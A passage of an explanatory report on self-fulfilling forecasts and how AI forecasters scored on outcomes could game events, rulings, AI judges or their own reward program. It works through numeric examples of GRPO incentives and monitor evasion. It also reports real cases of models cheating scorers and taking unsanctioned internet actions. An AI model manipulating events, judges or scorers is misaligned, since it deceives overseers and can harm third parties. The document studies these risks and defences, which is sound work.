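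Changing the score works in some cases. Oesterheld and colleagues construct scores for yes-or-no questions that keep the error as small as one likes, if the forecaster's influence has a known limit. These scores reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. A human forecaster might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half, and an AI system trained with such a score might forecast badly near one half. Any score that achieves the same precision has this defect, and for three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small.

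Boeken and colleagues instead remove the reward for predictability. They collect several outcomes that followed the same forecast, use them to estimate the q(1 − q) part of the loss, and subtract it. In the bridge example, the average loss would then be 0.04 for announcing 1 and zero for announcing 0.5. This method could suit a traffic forecast that affects drivers in much the same way every morning. It cannot work for a single election or one bridge's reopening, because it needs at least two outcomes. It also cannot distinguish between the accurate forecasts in the bank example, since all three would have an average loss of zero.

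### Forecasters who compete

A decision-maker could avoid much of the problem by asking for a forecast of what would happen under each available choice. The accuracy of such a forecast doesn't depend on which choice people make after reading it, but it gives the forecaster a new way to influence the decision.

Suppose Plan A gives the bridge a 50% chance of reopening on time, Plan B gives it 25%, and the council always picks the plan with the higher forecast. If the adviser forecasts honestly, the council picks Plan A and the adviser's expected Brier loss is 0.25. If the adviser claims that Plan A has a 20% chance, the council picks Plan B and the expected loss drops to about 0.19. Nobody discovers the lie, because the council never tries Plan A. The numbers come from an example by Othman and Sandholm, which Hudson and Boeken et al. also use.

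Hudson's remedy is to hire two advisers and score each on how much better they do than the other. Neither then gains by making the event more predictable, because that helps both equally. If both claim 20% for Plan A, they tie. If one switches to the honest 50%, the council picks Plan A, because it goes by the more favourable forecast for each plan. The honest adviser's expected loss is then 0.25 and the liar's is 0.34, so the honest adviser wins by 0.09.

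Hudson proves that under this kind of zero-sum competition, when no adviser can gain by changing only their own forecasts, the decision-maker picks the best option and receives honest forecasts for it. Among scores that treat all advisers, options and outcomes alike, only this kind of competition achieves that. In a small simulated environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, accuracy across the actions as a whole and the decision-maker's benefit both kept improving when models were trained with competition, whereas without it accuracy fell and the benefit levelled off.

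The proof assumes that all the advisers know the true probabilities. An adviser who knows much more than the rival about Plan B can expect to win if the council picks it, so they have a reason to push for it. Two copies of one AI model would have more nearly equal knowledge, and Hudson's simulations still worked when random variation made the forecasts differ slightly. But the copies would probably share mistakes, which competition between them would not expose.

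The choices must also be specific enough. In Hudson's example, a professor asks an adviser which restaurant to visit without saying what he would order. The adviser can nudge him towards a cheap dish by predicting that he won't enjoy the meal.

### Scoring only the forecasts nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) tries to remove the incentive by scoring only forecasts that people don't read. An AI oracle here is an AI system that only answers questions, not a blockchain protocol that settles bets.

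After the system answers, a random draw decides what happens to the answer. Usually, people read it, but only after the system has shut down without any reward. Occasionally, the answer stays hidden, and an automated checker waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it. The system can't predict the draw and gets no reward for changing readers' behaviour, so it does best by giving the answer that would be accurate if nobody read it.

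The drawback is that the forecasts people do read may be wrong. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a forecast was public, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned to predict almost perfectly what profits would be when nobody read the forecast, but its public forecasts stayed wrong. For example, a company that would have made 6 without a public forecast made 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. A public forecast of 10.5 would have been accurate.

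Heitzig objects that somebody who has just read a forecast is not in the world it describes. That is a serious fault for an investor who wants to know what a company will earn, but it can be an advantage in a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people want forecasts of danger to prevent themselves from coming true. A town that learns how many people a flood would kill if nobody heard the warning has the number it needs, and hopes to prevent those deaths.

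The scheme also depends on nobody seeing the forecast or finding a substitute for it. If the answer is hidden and the user puts the same question to a second AI system, people will act on the second system's answer instead. The first system may account for this and forecast a world where somebody has read a forecast. Hubinger and colleagues add that other AI systems might predict the hidden answer and act on it. They are more hopeful about asking a model to predict what would happen in a world with no powerful AI systems.

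The automated checker is another weak point. Hiding the forecast protects only against influence through people who read it. A system that could corrupt the checker, or the record the checker relies on, would benefit even if nobody had read its forecast.

Heitzig prefers to publish the forecast but not let the system choose among self-fulfilling answers. The system would report a range of probabilities calculated by a rule fixed in advance. Under simplifying assumptions, one end of the range is the event's probability if the system declined to answer, and the other is the self-fulfilling value that repeated questioning would reach from that starting point. The system still has to estimate how people would react to answers it never gives, and no outcome tests those estimates. A range is also less useful to someone who needs a single number.

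### How much audience it takes

The temptation to lie shrinks quickly as the forecaster's influence falls. In Chan's drift model, if an event has a 90% chance and the forecaster moves that chance only 1% of the way towards the forecast, the best lie lowers the expected Brier loss by less than 0.00002. Physically forcing a doubtful event can lower it by up to 0.25, so a forecaster with this little influence has far more to gain from paying the Millbrook crews.

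A forecast about whether an official will attend a ceremony could change the result even if the official is its only reader. But somebody has to act on the forecast for it to have an effect. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) shows that a forecaster has no incentive to make self-fulfilling forecasts when its answers cannot affect the outcomes used to score them. When a developer scores a model's training forecasts without publishing them or acting on them, the forecasts have no influence on the outcomes, and the ordinary proper score works as intended. To improve its score by manipulation, the model would need some other way to influence the event, the record or the resolver.

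## What AI systems scored on outcomes can reach, and what training would reward

Whether an AI system can influence the event, the record or the resolver depends on when the events take place, what tools its developers give it and what grades it. A forecaster trained on past questions can influence none of the three, and a live forecaster that can only search the web has almost no way to influence them. An agent with accounts, money and messaging could try to influence all three, and on small questions the event would probably be the easiest to change. If an AI judge reads and grades what the system writes, swaying the judge is even easier than changing the event.

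That covers only what each system could do. Training strengthens a behaviour when it earns more reward than the alternatives the system tried, and the usual training method treats changing the event very differently from swaying the judge.

### Questions whose answers already exist

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained a language model, Qwen3-32B, to forecast events that were over before training began. For each question, the model read only news published before a cutoff date and gave the probability that something would happen after it. The cutoffs for the 5,120 training questions ran from July 2024 to January 2025. Every event came later than the newest text the model had already learned from, so it could not remember the answers.

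A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted as the resolver, reading later news to decide whether each event had happened. It never saw the forecasts, and its training had finished, so nothing the forecaster did could change it. The reward was another proper scoring rule, the logarithm of the probability the forecaster had given to the right answer.

Suppose one of the questions had been whether the Millbrook Bridge would reopen by 30 June, with a cutoff of 1 June. By the time the model answers, the deadline is months past and the resolver has already ruled. No amount of money or skill would let the model speed up the crews' work or change the ruling by editing the county's website. On 293 questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus that were held out of training, the model's Brier loss fell from 0.247 to 0.179, and none of that improvement can have come from changing an event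 or a ruling.

The forecaster can still score better because of the resolver's mistakes without causing any. If the resolver tends to answer Yes whenever a newspaper announced an event in advance, without checking whether it took place, a forecaster that gives announced events a high probability will score well. Training would teach the model to predict a consistent error like this, so Turtel and colleagues' description of the resolver's errors as noise fits only the random ones.

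Some developers also let the model search for evidence on past questions, which creates a different shortcut, looking up the answer. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions and gave it web search. Their system never fetches prediction-market sites, drops anything dated after the cutoff, and has another AI model remove results that give away the outcome. A forecaster that got past these filters would be cheating, but it wouldn't change the event or the ruling. It would be like the trader who buys Yes after overhearing that the work on the bridge is done.

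Their reward also removes the incentive to skip uncertain questions, which human forecasters can do to protect their average. A *rollout*, one complete attempt by the model at a question, earns 1 minus the Brier loss if the model submits a forecast and 0.55 if it does not. An honest forecast has an expected reward of at least 0.75, even on a coin toss, so skipping lowers the expected reward.

It is less clear how a model trained on past events would behave if somebody later gave it live questions and more tools. Everitt and colleagues expect a system trained on independently produced answers to keep acting as if its own answer made no difference, even once it does. Hubinger and colleagues were less sure. Everitt and colleagues may be right about most models, but their expectation depends on behavior learned in training carrying over to a situation that never came up there.

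### Tomorrow's temperature in Dallas

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang et al., 2026) trains forecasters on events that have not happened yet. Each day, its system collects candidate events from 72 websites and turns them into yes-or-no questions. An AI model removes questions that nobody could check, that don't matter, or that would be unsafe to publish. About 2,000 remain, and the system picks 500 of them across many subjects. One sample question is whether the highest temperature in Dallas on 18 April will be between 84 and 85°F.

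At 20:00 the forecasting model receives the day's questions. It makes four separate attempts at each question, and must search the web at least once in each attempt before giving a probability. At 20:30 the next evening, the system looks up the answers, using separate software for each source. Each attempt's reward is the negative of its Brier loss, or −1 if the model failed to give a valid probability. The system discards questions whose answers it cannot find and uses the rest to update the model. Han and colleagues ran this cycle for eight days on three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the models' forecasts generally became more accurate.

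The Dallas question, unlike those in *Future-as-Label*, is still open when the model answers it, so somebody could change the result. If the weather station is as poorly guarded as the one at Charles de Gaulle, a person with a heater might be able to raise the reading. A forecaster scored with the Brier loss could push the reading past 85°F and forecast a near-certain No, which would score just as well as getting it into the two-degree range and forecasting a near-certain Yes.

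But the FutureWorld agent can only send queries to a search engine and read the results. It cannot write to anyone in Dallas or pay them. The system stores its forecasts until the answers arrive, so the forecasts cannot change the event by influencing readers. Han and colleagues also omit the background description that comes with some questions from the prompt, so the agent may not know which source will supply the answer.

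Searching does have one small effect on the world. If a question asked which term people searched for most on a given day, the agent's queries would count towards the answer. Four attempts at each of 500 questions come to 2,000 attempts a day. Their searches would make no visible difference to the count for a popular term, but they might for an obscure one.

The rulings are also out of the agent's reach. The software copies each answer from a website or database, so the agent would have to alter that source or break into the training system to change a ruling. Because each source has its own lookup software, a flaw in one program would affect only the questions that depend on it.

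So the main protection is the agent's lack of tools. Someone who had them could easily influence many of the questions. Han and colleagues also publish a daily set of test questions, and one example is which of 22 listed terms Google will mention on its next earnings call. Coinbase's chief executive settled bets of that sort in a few seconds, and anyone who can write to a speaker, including the same forecaster if it had an email account, can try to get a word into the speech.

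### An agent that can write and pay

Most research on AI forecasting concerns systems that only read. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) places agents that research freely on the open web at the highly agentic end of its range, and even these agents only gather evidence. But an agent that helps run a business might have an email account and a budget, and its owner might also score its forecasts.

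Suppose such an agent has to forecast whether the Millbrook Bridge will reopen by 30 June, and has not yet answered. It could try to change the event by paying $4,000 for extra crews, or more cheaply by writing to the county's engineer with reasons for one more inspection. The delay would suit a forecast of No. It could also try to distort the record by sending a false tip to the local paper. If Polymarket had listed the question and Polymarket's ruling determined the agent's score, the agent could propose a false answer with a $750 bond, or argue its case with the token holders on Discord.

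On a question this small, emailing the engineer looks like the best option. It takes almost no effort, one person may be able to grant the request, and the ruling that follows will be correct. On a question like the Iran peace deal, arguing over the wording is more promising, as it is for a human trader. If the resolver is a program that copies the answer from an official source, as in FutureWorld, arguing is useless and the agent can only try to manipulate the event or the source.

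A trader bears every cost in Nechepurenko's formula, but an agent rewarded with the negative Brier loss is scored only on its forecast and the outcome. If developers gave an agent a budget and only this reward, spending $4,000 of the owner's money to improve one score by 0.1 would count as a pure gain. The reward would be the same even if the agent had broken the law.

That makes even the Millbrook question worth attacking, although hardly anyone is betting on it. The agent is limited by how much it may spend, whom it may contact, and any penalties the developers add to the score.

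An agent with wide access to computers can also target the program that calculates its reward, an option few bettors have. Everitt and colleagues point out that this program is part of the world in which the agent acts, so the agent may be able to get more reward by changing the program than by doing its task. Researchers call this *wireheading*. The agent's score could be false even if nobody had tampered with the bridge, the county's website or the official ruling. This is a form of resolution manipulation because the event stays the same, although the interference comes one step after the ruling.

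### When an AI judge reads the answer

Outcomes are an unreliable guide to how well a forecaster reasoned. A model that forecasts 100% on a coin toss gets a perfect score half the time. In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that this lets models earn rewards without learning to search or reason properly. They propose also rewarding good reasoning, as judged by language models. Developers could make these judges more reliable by training them on experts' comparisons of different answers. Han and colleagues describe a live forecaster from UniPat AI whose developers already use a list of criteria to reward it for how it works instead of for being right.

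The same problem is worse for plans. Everitt and colleagues give the example of asking an AI system how to ensure a healthy climate in 100 years. Nobody can wait that long to reward the system, so someone has to judge the plan when the system produces it.

A judge that reads the system's answer is the easiest target, because the system writes directly to the judge that determines its reward and needs no accounts or money to do so. It could present a guess as the result of careful calculation, or mention each of the judge's criteria without meeting any of them. Neither tactic changes anything in the world, and a fully informed, honest judge would give the same grade with or without it, so a higher grade from the actual judge is equivalent to a false ruling.

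The system doesn't have to intend any of this. If a judge overrates answers that contain precise-looking percentages, training will make such percentages more common, whether or not they mean anything.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how far this can go on medical and scientific questions rather than forecasts. The researchers trained each model with one of two AI judges. The weaker judge agreed with the majority of a reference panel 76–82% of the time, and the stronger one 92% of the time. Under the weaker judge, the models' grades rose sharply, but the panel's grades for the same models rose much less and then levelled off. The stronger judge narrowed the gap, but throughout training it still credited answers with meeting some criteria that the panel said they had not met.

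The cheaper judge's grades kept moving further from the panel's as training went on, which random disagreement would not explain. The models were evidently learning what earned high grades from that particular judge. The panel can make mistakes too, so part of the gap may be ordinary disagreement.

A language model also makes the rulings in *Future-as-Label*, and it may be no harder to fool. But it never reads the forecasts, so the forecaster has no chance to persuade it.

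### One bridge and four attempts

The forecasting systems of Turtel, Han and Afifi all learn through *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at one question, and the training program compares their rewards. In the simplest version, an attempt's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average reward. Training makes the model's searches, reasoning and final forecast in that attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

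Training of this kind changes what a model does before it makes a forecast. In Afifi and colleagues' experiment, the number of searches the model attempted fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per rollout, although the reward has no term for searching. Such training might therefore also change how often a model acts in ways that influence the event.

The following example is this report's own analysis, not the papers'. A live forecaster that can send messages makes four attempts at the bridge question. In the first, it persuades the contractors to add a night shift and forecasts 0.95. It does nothing in the other three, forecasting 0.95 in the second and 0.5 in the third and fourth. The night shift works as intended, and the bridge reopens. Under the negative Brier loss, the average reward is −0.126.

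| Attempt | Forecast | Reward | Advantage | Advantage if the bridge had stayed shut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranges the night shift | 0.95 | −0.0025 | +0.124 | −0.326 |
| Does nothing | 0.95 | −0.0025 | +0.124 | −0.326 |
| Does nothing | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.124 | +0.326 |
| Does nothing | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.124 | +0.326 |

The night shift turned two bad forecasts into good ones, but the attempt that arranged it scored no better than the attempt that only made a confident forecast. All the attempts forecast the same bridge, so its reopening raises the reward of every attempt with a high forecast, and subtracting the average reward removes any gain that all the attempts share. The logarithmic score used by Turtel and colleagues gives different numbers, +0.321 and −0.321, but it also gives the two confident attempts the same reward.

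#### Where the sharing breaks down

The first attempt still has a positive advantage, so training makes both its forecast and its message to the contractors more likely. In practice, acting and confidence would go together, because a model that has just arranged a night shift has good reason to forecast 0.95, while one that has not should stay nearer 0.5. If they were unrelated, the effect on messages would average out over many questions, because attempts with a message would have bad forecasts as often as the others did.

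Suppose the other three attempts forecast 0.5. The average reward becomes −0.188, the acting attempt gets an advantage of +0.186, and each of the others gets −0.062. Training now favours the attempt that acted. Its higher reward comes from information the others could not have had, like that of the foreman who plans a delay and trades on his own plan.

This incentive weakens as the behaviour spreads. If the model usually arranges a night shift, it can also forecast 0.95 in an attempt where it does nothing, because at least one of the other three attempts will very likely have arranged one. When all four attempts forecast 0.95, every advantage is zero, so training would neither strengthen the habit further nor remove it.

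Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *ALPHABET* that subtracting the group's average preserves a proper scoring rule's incentive for honest forecasts. Their proof assumes that the model's forecasts are independent of the outcome, given the evidence the model has collected. This assumption holds in their experiments, which use past events, but fails for an attempt that can bring about what it forecasts.

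Sharing also requires all four attempts to take place in the same world. If developers train an agent in a simulation, each attempt may have its own simulated bridge, and only the one with the night shift reopens. In the original example, the acting attempt would then get +0.349, while the other confident attempt would get −0.551. An agent could learn to change events in a simulation and keep doing so in live work, even though training on live events would have rewarded it less.

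#### A ruling for everyone and a grade for one

A changed ruling, like a changed event, applies to every attempt. If one attempt got a false notice onto the county's website and the system looked up the answer there, the system would score all four attempts against the same false Yes. The attempt responsible would score higher than the others only if it alone had known to forecast 0.95.

An AI judge, however, grades each answer separately. Suppose four answers each deserve a grade of 0.6, but one contains a phrase that leads the judge to give it 0.8. The average is 0.65, so the inflated answer gets an advantage of +0.15 and each honest answer gets −0.05. Because the phrase raises only the grade of the answer that contains it, training directly makes the model more likely to use it.

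Some versions of GRPO also divide each advantage by the group's standard deviation, which measures the spread of its rewards. In this example, the inflated answer would then have an advantage of about +1.73. It would have the same advantage if the phrase had raised its grade by only 0.02, because the undivided advantage and the standard deviation would both be a tenth as large. Dividing makes exploiting a trivial flaw in the judge as rewarding as exploiting a serious one, at least when the other answers are equally good. Turtel and colleagues and Ye and colleagues leave this step out for the sake of accuracy. Ye and colleagues found that it made the probabilities worse but barely affected how often the model's favoured outcome came true.

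The two methods also differ in how likely the model is to try them, and training can strengthen only what the model happens to try. Four answers to one question will nearly always differ in wording, so if a judge favors a certain phrase, the grades will soon reflect it. But a model could make thousands of attempts without ever writing to a contractor, and a contractor who did receive such a message might ignore it.

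### Methods that carry over to other questions

A forecaster in training may answer 500 questions a day, so a method that works on most of them earns far more reward than one that works once. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) examines models trained against a checker that accepts some wrong answers. Training makes a kind of wrong answer more common if the checker accepts it on many questions, but suppresses it if the checker accepts it on only a few, because the model also tries it on the others and loses reward there. The analysis covers questions with one correct answer, so it applies to forecasting only by analogy.

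Suppose a phrase raises the judge's grade by 0.2 on nine questions in ten and lowers it by 0.2 on the tenth. The average gain is 0.16, so training will make the phrase more common. If the phrase instead raises the grade on only one question in ten and lowers it on the other nine, the average loss is 0.16, and the phrase will disappear.

Most ways of changing an event don't carry over to other events. A good argument for a night shift in Millbrook won't change the temperature in Dallas. But a model might learn a more general strategy, such as finding out who can decide the answer and writing to that person. This would work on questions about attendance, release dates and words in a speech, but would fail on most questions about weather or large markets. A capable model could learn to tell these two kinds of question apart.

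Resolvers differ in how much a manipulator could gain from a single weakness. *Future-as-Label* uses one AI model to resolve every question, so one way of misleading it might have worked thousands of times if the forecaster had been able to reach the model. FutureWorld uses separate lookup programs, so a manipulator would gain less from a flaw in any one of them. An AI judge reads every answer, which gives a manipulator a way to reach it, and it may have the same weaknesses each time, so the same trick could work repeatedly.

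### What AI systems have done so far

The best evidence on conduct comes from tests of software and hacking skills. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. When METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, it estimated that the model could complete tasks that take a person about 11 hours, with a 50% success rate, but counting them as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. METR considers neither figure reliable, but the gap suggests how much a model could gain from a scorer that missed the cheating.

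*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, their most common reason for joining in was to learn how their test's scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it.

Both cases concern scorers, so they are closer to resolution manipulation than to event manipulation. The nearest evidence of event manipulation comes from a hacking test that same month at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), where agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Some of these actions were aimed at real people and organisations. According to AISI's technical paper, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, the attempts failed, and it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people.

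None of these models was a forecasting system. The tests asked them to solve difficult technical problems, often by breaking into something, so the rate of misconduct is weak evidence of what a model would do when asked for the probability of rain. The two cases involving scorers may also reflect the test setting, because a scorer that runs on a computer is an obvious target for an agent whose task is to attack computers, and few of these tests gave an agent any reason to change an event in the outside world. Still, the incidents make it harder to dismiss the agent with accounts and messaging as a thought experiment.

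There appears to be no published case of a trained forecaster changing an event or a ruling to improve its score. This is weak reassurance, because the forecasters in at least three studies could hardly have done so. Turtel and colleagues and Afifi and colleagues trained on events that were already over, and Han and colleagues gave their agents only a search engine.

### How likely a developer is to notice

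A developer can usually see more of an AI system's conduct than an investigator can see of a trader's. The training program records each attempt, so the record would include a message to the contractors and the reasoning that led to it. A human trader could have arranged the same night shift over the phone, with no record of the conversation. Training records matter most for event manipulation, where the ruling is correct and gives nobody a reason to investigate.

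When an answer sways the judge, the file contains only that ordinary-looking answer, with no separate act to find. But the developer can give the same answer to other judges and compare the grades, as the researchers did with their reference panel. By contrast, a second opinion on the ruling would not reveal the night shift.

FutureWorld updates its model automatically on the evening after the forecast. If someone discovered a week later that an attempt had influenced the event, training would already have strengthened the behaviour, and further rounds might have built on it.

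If a monitor works fast enough to subtract a penalty from the reward, the chance of being caught lowers the expected reward for manipulation, just as it lowers a trader's expected profit. In the case where only the attempt that acted forecast 0.95, that attempt earned 0.2475 more than the others. A penalty of 1 point would cancel that gain on average if the monitor caught about a quarter of such acts. The same penalty would cancel the gain from the phrase that inflated a grade by 0.2 if the monitor caught a fifth of its uses.

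However, if a monitor catches only some acts, the uncaught ones keep their full advantage, so training may favour whatever the monitor tends to miss. METR took some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because it suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed something worse. METR warned that it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer signs of misconduct, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

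## Defences against changing the event

Suppose the trader who holds 10,000 Yes contracts on the Millbrook Bridge pays for a night shift, and the bridge reopens on time. Neither a better resolver nor a stronger appeals process would have stopped her, because Yes is the correct resolution. A reliable resolver even helps her slightly. If the resolver picked the wrong answer 5% of the time, raising the bridge's chance of reopening on time from 10% to 60% would raise the chance of a Yes ruling by only 45 percentage points, from 14% to 59%. With a perfect resolver, the chance of a Yes ruling would rise by the full 50 points.

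Defences against event manipulation therefore have to leave her nothing she can change, or make changing it a bad investment.

### Questions that nobody can settle alone

A platform can refuse to list questions that one person or a small group can decide, and it can often ask a broader question instead. Rather than ask about the Millbrook Bridge, it might ask whether the county will finish at least 25 of its 40 road projects on time. Suppose each of the other 39 projects has a 60% chance, independently of the rest. The bridge then decides the answer only if exactly 24 of the others finish on time, which has about a 13% chance of happening. The night shift would raise the chance of Yes by about 6 percentage points instead of 50, and the trader's contracts would gain about $640 instead of $5,000. Averaging Bitcoin's price over 60 seconds similarly reduced the effect of each push.

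The broader question is less useful to a driver who only wants to cross at Millbrook. It also becomes easy to manipulate if the count reaches 24 with one project left.

Under American law, an exchange that offers event contracts to the public must register with the CFTC and may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". The exchange itself certifies that a contract complies, so a company with a commercial interest in listing the contract makes the first judgement. In March 2026, CFTC guidance described exchanges as the front-line regulators on this point, according to The Block's *CFTC unveils sweeping rule proposal for fast-growing prediction markets*. Exchanges must also monitor trading in real time, as the law firm Katten notes in *Game Plan or Game Changer*.

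In June the CFTC went further and proposed a rule, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), for contracts that involve unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war or gaming. Cahill's *CFTC Event Contract Proposal Outlines the Way Ahead for Prediction Markets* (2026) explains that the rule would replace a categorical ban on these subjects with a review of each contract. A particular risk of manipulation would count against a contract. The CFTC was wary of contracts on specific crimes because they might encourage someone to commit the crime, but it saw little danger in contracts on an area's crime rate over a long period. In sport, the proposal favoured contracts on final scores and season-long statistics over those that depend on one person's actions.

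The CFTC also argued that some of these contracts are worth little as forecasts. Most people with real insight into a referee's calls in a particular game cannot lawfully trade on them, so the price reflects everyone else's guesses. If so, the public loses little when an exchange drops such a contract. The argument is weaker for a product release, because hundreds of employees may each know something about it and few of them could delay it.

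The CFTC approved the final rule on 4 December 2026, to take effect in 60 days, according to The Block's *CFTC moves to cement sports betting oversight with public interest rule* (2026). The rule limits contracts related to terrorism, assassination, war and gaming, and treats "gaming" as the game itself, not as betting in general. States still dispute the CFTC's authority over sports contracts, and the Supreme Court may have to settle the dispute.

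Many small questions fall outside this special review. In June the CFTC gave attendance at a football game as an example of what is not gaming, because ticket buyers, not players, determine it. By the same reasoning, a bet on whether President Trump would attend the World Cup final would escape the review, although he alone could decide the outcome. Only the general standard would apply, and the exchange would certify its own compliance.

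Strict rules at home may also send bettors to offshore platforms with less supervision, a risk the CFTC counted as a reason to allow a contract. Ledgerwood and colleagues point out that the suspicious bet on Maduro's removal took place on a Polymarket exchange not registered with the CFTC.

### Keeping influential people out

An exchange can instead list the question and bar people who could decide the outcome from trading on it. For the bridge, these might include the contractor's staff, the steel supplier and the county's engineers. The CFTC's June proposal counted such bans in a contract's favour when they protect against the misuse of inside information. Nechepurenko would either restrict people with material influence over an event or require them to disclose more and accept closer monitoring.

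Barring players from betting on their own games prevents the simplest scheme, in which a player bets against himself and then plays badly. But he can still let somebody else place the bet and share the winnings. In a basketball case that Ledgerwood and colleagues cite, a player deliberately pulled out of two games so that bets on his underperformance would win. A gambler who had placed such bets received a two-year prison sentence. An exchange that had barred only the player would have had to discover his link to the gambler to detect the scheme.

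The exchange also needs a new list for every contract. At public companies, the likely insiders hold much the same jobs everywhere, such as chief executive and chief financial officer. But the people who could delay the Millbrook Bridge have nothing to do with a vote in Congress, and the exchange may not know who they are.

A list of barred traders made in advance also misses anyone who buys influence later. The trader who pays for the night shift has no connection with the bridge until she calls the contractor. A ban on trading by county staff and contractors would still let her trade, and it would exclude some of the people who know most about the work.

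### Capping the size of a bet

A position limit applies to everyone, so the exchange doesn't have to know in advance who might interfere. Manipulation pays only when NΔq exceeds K + D + X, and the limit caps N, the number of contracts a trader holds. The night shift costs the same however many contracts the trader holds, so if the limit is low enough, the trader's gain can't cover that cost.

The earlier bridge example left out the costs of trading and the risk of punishment. Suppose these together come to N²/100,000 dollars, because large purchases push up the price and attract attention. The night shift costs $4,000 and adds $0.50 to the expected value of each contract.

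| Contracts held | Expected gain | Night shift | Trading and detection | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | $2,500 | $4,000 | $250 | −$1,750 |
| 10,000 | $5,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| 25,000 | $12,500 | $4,000 | $6,250 | +$2,250 |
| 40,000 | $20,000 | $4,000 | $16,000 | $0 |

Any cap below 10,000 contracts would make the night shift a losing investment. A cap of 30,000 would have no effect, because the trader's most profitable position is 25,000. Nechepurenko proves more generally that when trading and detection costs rise at an increasing rate as the position grows, an enforceable limit reduces the maximum profit from manipulation only if it is below the size the manipulator would otherwise choose.

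A position cap must be enforceable to deter the scheme. Under a cap of 8,000 contracts, a trader with one account loses $640. If she opens a second account and fills both, she holds 16,000 contracts and makes $1,440, even if splitting the position doesn't reduce her total trading and detection costs. She could also buy a related contract, such as one on the bridge reopening by mid-July, or trade on another platform. Nechepurenko therefore wants limits to apply to a trader's combined position across all linked accounts and related contracts. Identity checks help enforce such limits, but they can't reveal every account's real owner or every bet placed elsewhere.

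Caps also work badly against acts that cost the trader little. If she could get the same effect by sending an email that cost her $10 in time and trouble, a position of just over 20 contracts would make it profitable. A cap low enough to prevent this would end nearly all honest trading. Even a looser cap reduces what bettors can earn from careful research, so the price will reflect less of it.

### When a suspicious profit is not evidence

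The remaining term in the condition is D, the expected cost of detection and punishment. Raising it requires somebody to show that a trader caused the event, and a large, well-timed profit isn't enough to show that. Suppose 10,000 people each bet on a different outcome with a 1% chance. About 100 of them will win honestly. If five other people rigged their events, an investigator who looks at all the winners has about 105 suspects, only five of them guilty. Losing bettors will readily accuse any of them, and Ledgerwood and colleagues expect many false alarms from these accusations.

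Investigators usually compare suspicious share trading with a normal pattern, taken from similar companies or from an earlier period. Ledgerwood and colleagues explain why event contracts seldom have such a pattern. Many concern unique events, such as whether the United States will acquire part of Greenland in 2026, so there is hardly anything to compare them with. Many also trade for only a few weeks or months, which leaves little data. The people with influence also change from one contract to the next, so investigators can't simply watch the same few traders.

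These difficulties are smaller for contracts that repeat. Dai and colleagues had thousands of five-minute Bitcoin windows to compare, but they still could not show who had pushed the price.

The CFTC and the exchanges have no authority over a basketball game or a building site, so they depend on leagues and employers for much of the evidence. Nechepurenko suggests grading each alert by what its evidence can support. A profitable bet before an event would justify checking the trader's identity and duties, but not a finding of misconduct.

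Better identity records should make those checks easier. The CFTC published a rule on 23 November 2026, with staggered compliance dates (Foley & Lardner, *CFTC Finalizes Event-Contract Data Reporting Rule*, 2026). Tupikova (2026) reports in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* that the rule requires exchanges to collect data on traders' identities and that the new regime starts on 29 January 2027. With names, an investigator could connect several accounts to one trader or discover that the trader works for the steel supplier, but would still have to find out why the steel arrived late.

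### Payments that make sabotage unprofitable

A company that runs its own forecasting contest can design the payments so that it doesn't have to catch participants who manipulate the event. Shi and colleagues looked for payment schemes under which no participant gains by making things worse for the organiser. They call such schemes *principal-aligned*, where the principal is the organiser, who pays for the forecasts.

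For a yes-or-no question, the payment after the organiser's preferred outcome must be at least as large as the payment after the other outcome, whatever the participant forecasts. Payments must also still follow a proper scoring rule, or participants would have a reason to misreport their beliefs.

Suppose the county asks a site engineer how likely the bridge is to reopen on time and pays $100 × (1 − Brier loss). If he forecasts 0.1, he gets $19 if the bridge reopens and $99 if it doesn't, so he would gain $80 by holding up the work. The county can fix this by adding a flat $100 if the bridge reopens:

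| Forecast | Ordinary payment: reopens | Ordinary payment: stays shut | With bonus: reopens | With bonus: stays shut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| 0.1 | $19 | $99 | $119 | $99 |
| 0.5 | $75 | $75 | $175 | $75 |
| 0.9 | $99 | $19 | $199 | $19 |

The bonus is the same for every forecast, so the engineer still does best by reporting what he believes. A smaller bonus would not work for every forecast, because an engineer who forecasts 0 would still earn more if the bridge stayed shut.

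The bonus also removes his reason to make the outcome certain before he forecasts. If the bridge has a 60% chance of opening, an honest forecast earns him $76 on average under the ordinary payment. He could earn $100 by keeping the bridge shut and forecasting 0. With the bonus, the honest forecast earns $136 on average, and sabotage would reduce that to $100.

With more than two outcomes, the condition leads to payments of the form

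g(x) + g′(x)(u − x)

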